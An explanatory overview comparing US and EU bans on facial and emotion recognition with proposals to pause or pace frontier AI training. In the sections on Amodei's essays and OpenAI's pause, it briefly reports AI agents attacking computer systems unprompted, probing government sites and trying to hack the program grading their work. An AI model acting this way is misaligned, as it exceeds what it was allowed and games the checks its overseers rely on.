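# Bans and moratoria on AI: facial and emotion recognition bans compared with calls to pause frontier AI

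## What bans and pauses are, and who asks for them

Two movements have tried to stop different parts of artificial intelligence. One grew out of opposition to surveillance. In 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to forbid its police and other departments to use facial recognition, as Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. Boston and Portland later enacted similar restrictions, according to Rutgers Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). The other movement grew out of the fear that the most capable AI systems could escape human control or cause harm on a very large scale. Its best-known demand came in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's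 leading model, for at least six months. The movement against surveillance has produced laws, while the movement for a pause has produced letters, bills and a few voluntary halts by companies.

### The terms

A ban forbids an activity and has no end date, so it stands until someone repeals it. A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. For example, a fisheries authority might close a cod ground until the stock recovers. A use ban forbids people to use a technology for some purpose, or forbids some class of people to use it, but leaves its development legal. A school can ban phones in lessons, for instance, while shops continue to sell them.

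A training pause halts the building of AI models above a stated level of capability or computing power. Similarly, a city might stop approving towers of more than thirty storeys while engineers rewrite the fire code, but still allow lower buildings and let people stay in existing towers. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter likewise covered neither AI research in general nor systems already on the market.

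Campaigners and legislators do not always use these words consistently, so a measure's end condition is a better guide to its type than its title. California's restriction on facial recognition in police body cameras was both a use ban and a moratorium, because it covered one use and was temporary. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but this is a moratorium because it would end once scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and the public strongly supported it. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a US bill that would be a ban, because it would forbid superintelligence permanently. A moratorium may still last as long as a ban if nobody can certify that its end condition has been met.

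"Pacing", a word that AI companies took up in 2026, means slowing development without a general stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argues for slowing it down. One of his measures is a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This is a training pause for Anthropic but at most a slowdown for the industry, since no other company has to follow.

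### What the technologies do

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with others in a database. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, divides the process into three parts. A detector finds the face in a photograph, then centers and resizes it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. A feature extractor converts the pixels into a set of numbers called a template. In current systems the extractor is a neural network, and developers train it on varied photographs of many people until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. Finally, a comparator takes two templates and produces a similarity score, usually from 0 to 1. No two photographs of a face are identical, so even pictures of the same person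 match only to some degree. The system reports a match when the score is above a threshold, which MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes as a setting that the user selects.

Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but misses more true ones. False matches also become more likely as the database grows. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, while a police search may take millions. If two strangers had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a single search of 12 million faces would produce about twelve false matches. The best algorithms of 2023 found the correct entry in 99.9% of searches of a mugshot database of that size, according to the National Academies, but those photographs were posed and well lit, and accuracy falls sharply without such conditions. The 99.9% figure also doesn't measure how often a system wrongly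 matches a person who is not in the database. That error matters most in live facial recognition, which continuously scans everyone who passes a camera, most of whom the police have no reason to look for.

Emotion recognition software infers feelings or intentions from the face, voice or body. Its makers offer it as a way to tell, for instance, whether a pupil is bored or a job applicant is nervous. News reports often confuse it with facial recognition, but *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two: recognition compares two faces, while characterization sorts a single face by emotion, age, gender or some other trait. A fingerprint or birth certificate can show whether a facial recognition match is right, but no such record exists for an emotion. A camera may measure a frown correctly and the software may still be wrong to infer anger from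 it, so a sharper picture does not solve the problem. Opponents can therefore object that emotion recognition does not work. They may have the opposite worry about facial recognition. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, told Mehrotra in 2019 that the biggest concern was "that it'll get too good".

A frontier training run produces one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data, and computers adjust the numbers slightly after each error. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A pause can apply to either stage. Anthropic's delay concerns pre-training, while Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training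 run over cyber risks* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 and a longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned run.

Proposals often define the frontier by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because nobody can know a model's abilities before it exists. Quartz (2026) reported that a framework Anthropic put to the US Congress in June 2026 would require independent safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer also passes a threshold for AI revenue or research spending. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about twelve days. Training at this scale therefore takes a large data center, which is why advocates of a pause think outsiders could detect a violation. Police use of facial recognition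 is much harder to detect, because an officer can run a photograph through an app.

### The two camps

The people who ask for these measures come largely from two research and campaigning communities, which took formal shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). One, the AI ethics community, prioritizes present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labor abuse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers meet at conferences on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and on AI, ethics and society (AIES). Its institutions include the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, and the AI Now Institute in New York. Older civil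 liberties groups do much of the work of winning bans. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union helped draft San Francisco's ordinance, and a coalition of 25 privacy, civil rights and justice groups wrote to the city in support.

The AI safety camp puts catastrophic risks first, above all the loss of human control over AI. Roytburg and Miller trace it to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Its researchers study, for example, how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, or how to stop a system from earning a high score without doing the task its designers meant. The Future of Life Institute is its most prominent author of open letters. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the protest group PauseAI also campaign for a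 halt. Many of the camp's members work in the AI industry, which is unusual for a movement that wants to restrain an industry. Amodei, for example, worked on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers explain the same failure differently. If hiring software turns down qualified women, a safety researcher is likely to ask whether the designers gave it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose past decisions supplied the data and who profits from the system. The safety researcher can easily go on to worry about more capable systems with wrong objectives, and the ethics researcher to ask whether an employer should use the software at all.

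Two studies have tried to measure how far apart the camps are. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,555 papers on how much each engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4% of them as "disengagement". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores can't establish that. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never addresses the other field, and a study of biased loan decisions may have had no reason to. Only 32 papers counted as outright confrontation, while 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems.

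Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. But among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords. Keywords are a loose test, but this overlap suggests that the two communities are not fully separate. Many people belong to neither camp. About 94% of the 102,329 papers published at those conferences fell outside both fields, and the city councillors, police chiefs and voters who decide on bans mostly have no stake in the dispute.

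People in the same camp can want different policies. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement about AI systems that design their own successors, a classic safety concern. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers "don't want a pause".

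### Five questions to ask of any ban

The table uses five questions to compare a rule against police use of a camera system with a halt to the training of large models, though the two have little in common on the surface. The answers are typical, and individual laws and proposals differ from them.

| Question | Use ban on facial or emotion recognition | Pause on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| What is stopped? | Particular uses; developers may go on building and selling | New models above a threshold; existing models stay in use |
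| Who is bound? | Public bodies such as police departments, sometimes employers or schools | The few companies able to train such models |
| Who decides? | A city council or a legislature | The companies, a national government, or several governments together |
| How is compliance checked? | Audits, public records, lawsuits | Monitoring of chips and data centers, inspectors inside companies |
| What ends the ban? | Repeal, or an expiry date | A date, or a condition such as agreed safety standards |

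How a ban or pause can be enforced depends on whom it binds. A city that binds only its own departments needs nobody else's consent and can demand their records. But San Francisco's ordinance, for example, left private companies free to use facial recognition and share the results with the police. A training pause does little if it binds one company while competitors carry on, so the 2023 letter called for a pause that would include "all key actors" and that outsiders could verify. No city can order such a pause, and perhaps no single country can.

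The last question determines who can restart the work. When OpenAI halted the training of its latest models in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company that paused would therefore also decide when to resume. If a legislature writes an expiry date into a law, that date determines when the restriction ends. If it requires scientific agreement, it has to specify who speaks for the scientists.

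There is more evidence about use bans than about pauses. Use bans have been in force in American cities for years, so researchers can observe what police departments did under them and compare crime and arrests. No government has imposed a general pause on frontier training. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that the accord AI companies signed at the White House that month left them to police themselves. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can stop for a while when it chooses to, but not what would happen if a government ordered every company to stop, including those that did not want to. The evidence on that question is mostly arguments, designs for enforcement, opinion surveys and analogies with other technologies.

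## What facial and emotion recognition laws prohibit

American bans on facial recognition mostly restrict governments rather than companies. The table compares four laws, based on the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), the Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* and the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021).

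| Law | Who must comply | What they may not do | Main exceptions | Remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | City departments, except the sheriff and district attorney when they certify that an investigation needs the technology | Obtain, keep, access or use the software or its results | Results that arrive unrequested; federally regulated parts of the airport and port | Lawsuit for a court order, after the city has had 30 days to correct the breach |
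| Boston, 2020 | City agencies, officials, contractors and vendors | The same, and make agreements for others to do it on the city's behalf | Evidence about a specific crime that the city did not request; unlocking devices; a federal law on missing children | Deletion of the data; lawsuit by any person for a court order, with legal fees; staff discipline |
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 (private businesses) | Private people and companies in places open to the public | Use the software | Legal obligations; unlocking one's own devices; face detection in social media apps | Lawsuit for actual damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater |
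| Maine, 2021 | State, county and local agencies and their staff | Obtain, keep, access, request or use the software or its results, or arrange for others to | Serious crimes, with probable cause; identifying dead or missing people; license fraud | Deletion of the data; lawsuit for a court order; staff discipline |

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed its ordinance 10 to 1, and it became law in June 2019 without the mayor's signature. The original version barred departments from even possessing face recognition software, which many phones include. The board's December amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), lets a department keep a product with built-in face recognition if it needs the product for other essential work, does not use the face recognition feature and cannot delete it.

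The same amendment limited the ban to face recognition on software and devices that the city issues. Read literally, that wording does not cover a match that another police force produces on its own system. But a separate clause excuses a department that receives a match by accident only if it did not request one, and that condition would make little sense if requesting a match were allowed.

Later changes to San Francisco's surveillance rules have left the ban in place. Proposition E, which voters approved in March 2024, lets the police use new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy for approval, but the city code applies the face recognition ban "notwithstanding" the rest of its chapter. The Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) then required departments to report on surveillance technology every two years instead of every year.

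Boston's ban changed little at first because, according to the City of Boston, the city was not using facial recognition when the council voted unanimously for the ban. The council's committee learned that the police considered the technology unreliable. The ordinance covers third parties only when they act "on behalf of Boston" or its officials, although Lydia Edwards, who chaired the committee, wrote that the amended version would also cover private surveillance under a government permit. Connecticut Public (2020) reported that private companies and federal agencies such as the FBI could still use facial recognition in the city. The ordinance also keeps illegally obtained matches out of proceedings before city bodies, which do not include the state courts that hold criminal trials.

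Portland unanimously passed two ordinances. One applied to city bureaus immediately and the other to private businesses from January 1, 2021, according to the City of Portland. The private rule covers places such as shops, hotels and restaurants, but not homes or genuinely private clubs. It is the only one of the four laws that lets the person harmed collect money, and a business that violates it for a month risks owing at least $30,000 to each successful claimant. The rule for bureaus exempts software that finds faces in a recording to blur them before release, according to Digital Watch's *Portland city (USA) introduces restrictions on facial recognition technology*.

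Maine's law works more like a permit system than a ban. Police officers may not run facial recognition searches themselves, but they may ask the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles to run one, or ask the State Police to request one from the FBI or another state's licensing agency. The officer needs probable cause to believe that the person in the image committed a serious crime, generally one punishable by at least a year in prison, but does not need a judge's approval. Both agencies must log the requests, and the public can see the offense under investigation and the suspect's race and sex, but not the suspect's name. A New Hampshire bill would require a warrant. It was in committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

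The Boston and Maine laws probably cover emotion recognition, although none of these four laws mentions it. Both define their subject to include "capturing information about an individual" from the physical characteristics of the face, which would include an official using software to infer anger from a suspect's expression. San Francisco's definition covers only identifying people or verifying who they are, and Portland's rule for businesses applies only to searches against a collection of images.

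An industry count in May 2024 found bans in 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus Vermont. The total depends on what counts as a ban. It includes Vermont's moratorium, which bars police from using facial recognition until the legislature approves it (VTDigger, 2020), but leaves out Maine's statewide law, presumably because of its exceptions. A few places have also repealed or loosened their bans. Springfield and several other Massachusetts cities have bans. The state House passed new limits in 2022, but the Senate did not take them up, and legislators tried again in 2025.

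### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists the practices the Act prohibits, bars police from using "real-time remote biometric identification", which includes live facial recognition, in places open to the public. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that this clause bans police use of such systems but not their sale.

Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes three exceptions. Police may search for particular victims or missing people, respond to a specific danger, or track down suspects. The last exception applies only to crimes listed in the Act's Annex II that carry a sentence of at least four years, as INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* explains. A national law must also permit the use, and police need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without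 approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

Police can therefore use live facial recognition in the EU if their country passes a law for it. They may also run a stored photograph through a database after a crime, which the Act classifies as high-risk rather than prohibited. The police clause also doesn't cover shops that scan their customers' faces, though data protection law may forbid it.

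Article 5 also prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), gives the example of a tool that extracts faces from social media sites to create a database of several billion images. This provision restricts suppliers, which none of the four American laws does.

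Under the emotion recognition ban, companies may not sell or use AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The German agency's examples are a system that tracks call center employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, and one that monitors whether students are paying attention. The Act does not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so a device that detects when a truck driver is sleepy is legal.

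This ban applies only at work and school. Elsewhere, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk but allows it, so a store may still use software to guess whether shoppers are pleased, and the police may use it on a suspect. Products with several functions are harder to classify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of a program designed mainly to transcribe meetings but also able to infer the speakers' emotions. It is unclear whether the ban covers it.

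The prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2, 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By early 2026 no authority had announced any enforcement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Enforcement is divided among national authorities, sometimes several in one country. An Irish bill, for example, would make the Workplace Relations Commission responsible for the ban on emotion recognition at work, and the data protection and media regulators responsible for parts of other prohibitions.

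The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without weakening these bans. The amendment delayed the obligations for many high-risk systems by 16 months, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Those systems include the facial and emotion recognition systems that remain legal, so the bans are in force well before the rules for permitted uses.

The amendment also prohibited AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A developer of a general-purpose image generator can breach them by releasing it without reasonable safeguards. However, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the prohibition should not stop developers from building the technical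 capability. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Article 5 can therefore keep a product off the market, but it does not give anyone the power to stop a training run.

### Errors and wrongful arrests

Much of the early evidence against facial analysis software came from *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misidentified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

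The programs labeled faces as male or female rather than matching them with a database, so these are not error rates for police searches, though politicians sometimes use them as if they were. State Representative Homar Gomez cited "error rates as high as 35% for Black women" in support of the 2025 Massachusetts bills, according to Vermont Public's *Legislators, advocates again seek to tighten facial recognition tech in Massachusetts* (2025). This appears to be the 2018 figure, which was out of date within a year for some of the products. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%.

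The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms on about 18 million photographs for its *Face Recognition Vendor Test, Part 3* (2019). In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In database searches, African American women had the highest rates of false matches. The gaps varied widely between algorithms and were very small for some of the most accurate. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did not produce more false matches for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data was part of the cause.

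Accuracy has improved greatly since then, with the best algorithms reaching a 99.9% success rate in 2023, but the gaps remain. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police there use to search their national database. In the results, made public in 2025, searches at one setting for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. A police force's results therefore depend on which algorithm it buys and what threshold it sets, and good laboratory results do not guarantee that a product already in use performs as well.

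The ratio between groups' false match rates can also stay large while the harm shrinks. Suppose the rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million for one group, and from 10 in 10,000 to 10 in a million for another. The second group still has ten times the risk, but its false matches have fallen by 99%. This should largely satisfy someone who objects to the number of innocent people under suspicion, but not someone who objects to the inequality.

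In the test that campaigners cited most often in 2019, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software. The software wrongly matched 28 members with criminals, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019). Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, which was lower than the company recommended for police work. The objection is fair as a criticism of the error rate, but nothing in the product prevented a police department from using the default too.

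By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had identified at least eight people whom American police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Later reporting added others, including Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025 for an offense committed by a much shorter man. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not tell defendants that they used the software. No such arrest was publicly known when San Francisco voted. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, the first to receive wide attention, became news the day Boston's council passed its ban.

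A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if someone treats the match as sufficient without checking, for example, where the suspect was at the time. Under Maine's law, a match cannot establish probable cause without other evidence. A rule like this would help even if the software never improved, and it does not require a ban.

### Whether faces reveal emotions

Scientific criticism of emotion recognition concerns not only its error rates but also its premise that faces reliably show emotions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial movements. They found that people scowl when angry, or smile when happy, more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face. Barrett estimated that less than 30% of angry people scowl. People also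 scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or a bad joke, and expressions vary between cultures and situations. A program that equates a scowl with anger will therefore miss most angry people and misidentify some others as angry.

Other researchers think faces carry more information than this. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen and colleagues, used machine learning to analyze six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of event, such as weddings or fireworks, in different parts of the world. But an average over millions of videos can't establish what one worker feels at a given moment, which is what an employer monitoring that worker needs to know.

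The review visibly influenced the EU AI Act. Recital 44, part of the preamble that explains the law's reasons, lists the same three shortcomings as the review: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability.

### The grounds for each law

These laws rest on two main objections. The first is that the technology makes errors, which better software could in principle fix. The second is that it enables mass surveillance, which becomes a greater worry as the software improves. Either objection can involve racial injustice. A system might misidentify Black people more often, or police might use an accurate system mostly in Black neighborhoods.

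San Francisco's ordinance is based mainly on concerns about surveillance. Its findings state that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to "live free of continuous government monitoring", but do not mention accuracy. Aaron Peskin, who sponsored the ordinance, likewise said the city could have "security without being a security state".

The council in Somerville, outside Boston, gave two reasons for its ban. City of Somerville's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019) compares face surveillance in public to requiring everyone to show photo ID at all times, and cites the technology's lower accuracy for women, young people and people of color.

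Boston and Portland relied more on accuracy. Boston's preamble states that the technology is less accurate for African American and Asian American faces, and that bias could harm communities that already face more surveillance. Portland's rule for businesses first cites the misidentification of women and people of color, then the trade in people's face data. The city describes its rule as a safeguard "until better infrastructure and policies are in place", which sounds like a moratorium, but neither city's law has an expiry date or an accuracy standard that would end it. Both bans would still apply to a perfectly accurate system, although its seller would have a strong argument for repeal.

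Maine's statute does not state its reasons, so they have to be inferred from its rules. The requirement for other evidence before an arrest guards against error. The statute also limits searches to serious crimes and requires that outside agencies run them. These limits would matter even with perfect software, because they prevent the police from identifying people merely because a camera recorded them, such as at a protest.

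The EU's restriction on live facial recognition is based mostly on concerns about surveillance. The Act's preamble cites the feeling of being constantly watched and the risk that people will avoid public gatherings, with biased errors as an additional problem. The exceptions fit this reasoning because they allow a search for a particular person but not routine scanning of crowds.

The first reason given for the ban on emotion recognition is that the technology is unreliable, but that can't explain the exception for medicine and safety. If software could never infer an emotion, it would be no more useful in a hospital than in a call center. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may be unable to refuse and a wrong inference can lead to a lost job or a lower grade. That reason would still apply if the technology improved, because an employer who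 could reliably detect resentment among staff would have even more power over them.

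## What proposals to pause frontier AI would stop

The laws on facial recognition define what they forbid in some detail, because officials and judges have to apply them. Most proposals to pause frontier AI are open letters or essays, and many do not define their central terms. So far only voluntary steps by companies and moratoria on building data centers have taken effect.

### Pauses on training

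The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but gave no way to measure power, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. A company could have argued that its next model was exempt because it was better at some tasks and worse at others. The limit is also fixed, and companies have since trained many models far better than GPT-4, so it would stop much more work today than in 2023.

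The signers wanted the laboratories to agree on the pause themselves, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not do so quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would audit compliance. The signers also wanted policymakers to set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm, among other measures. The pause would last at least six months, but the letter did not specify whether training could resume after that if the protocols were unfinished.

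More than 31,000 people signed, but no laboratory announced a pause and no government ordered one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

Even some people who now want a slowdown think the 2023 pause would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that models at that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause meant to allow time for laboratory research, but it is weaker against the rest of the letter, because governments could have started to set up regulators and audits regardless of what models could do then.

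The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would stop the development of AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which does not exist yet. Companies could go on training better models below that level, so the statement is in this respect narrower than the 2023 letter. An enforceable rule would need a limit that inspectors could measure before training, and one proposed treaty uses compute for this purpose.

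Both conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, would be hard to judge. Polls could measure public support, but someone would have to decide what percentage counts as strong. Scientific consensus would be harder to judge because scientists would have to agree on a prediction about a system that nobody has built. The statement also does not specify who should impose the prohibition, whereas the 2023 letter called first on laboratories and then on governments.

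The statement's vagueness probably helped it attract supporters who agree on little else. The signers include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that five Nobel laureates signed and calls the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's pages give two signature totals, 71,390 and 134,015. No government has adopted the prohibition.

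### Slowing down without a pause

In July 2026, AI company employees asked for tools to pace AI development, giving their reasons in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. The request covers only "automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to do AI research. If the tools were built, governments would still have to decide whether to use them.

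By September 2026 the statement had 1,386 signers, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

Amodei's September essay went further and called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

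He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

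Anthropic committed to the first step. The essay set no speed or dates for the other two, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

The White House accord that six AI companies signed later that month covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei credits it with encouraging steps similar to his outside evaluators, but it did not bring the limits on progress he had asked for.

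Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes another passage, in which Amodei would let the government block a model's release and also "internal frontier training" that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei rejects a general pause, but this power would allow the government to stop an individual training run. None of the facial recognition laws gives officials comparable power over a developer.

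The law would set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The essay's most specific proposal is a waiting period. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period substantially. The company could meanwhile test the model and use it for other work, so the proposal is closer to a temporary ban on one use of the model than to a pause in training. Much would depend on the definition of "significantly greater", because a company that improved its model in many small steps might argue that no single step triggered the wait.

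According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic's own wait is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90 because AI companies are under pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects dangerous requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. Amodei argues that even the six-week delay to pre-training is a real sacrifice, because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

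On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. Unlike a waiting period, which only slows development, these limits would restrict how capable AI becomes. Altman and Brockman expect the limits to change over time, so any ceiling might not be permanent.

### Moratoria on data centers

Other proposals would restrict the data centers where companies train and run AI. The best known, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide, including projects already under way. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it as S. 4214 in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version, H.R. 9442.

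The bill defines an AI data center in two ways. A facility of any size qualifies if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not explain. A facility also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI computing, such as liquid cooling or racks that each receive at least 20 kilowatts. The second definition would cover a large new site even if its owner claimed it had another purpose.

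The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez describe as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" would not stop anyone from training a model (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). A company could use its existing data centers, train for longer or find more efficient methods. The bill would instead limit the growth of the country's total compute, so its effect on frontier models would be small at first and increase each year.

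A company might respond by building abroad, so the bill would forbid exporting computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Even the United States does not yet have such laws, so the export ban would initially rule out most or all foreign customers. It could slow countries that depend on American chips, but not production beyond the reach of US export controls.

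The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and expressly lifted it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them. New data centers could not raise household electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and the communities around them could refuse them. Some of these conditions are so broad that opponents could always argue that a law fell short. In practice, a majority in Congress could decide what was sufficient, since it could repeal the moratorium at any time.

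The bill combines the two camps' concerns more than any other proposal does. Its review of AI products would protect "privacy and civil rights, and the future of humanity". Its findings quote the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement, and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also cite predictions of mass unemployment and of surveillance so thorough that citizens will always behave well.

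Most of the political support for data center moratoria comes from more immediate concerns. On November 17, 2026, the environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference where House Democrats and newly elected members supported the bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained of higher costs, strain on the power grid, and dirty air and water. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts also criticized the White House for ignoring the dangers of AI.

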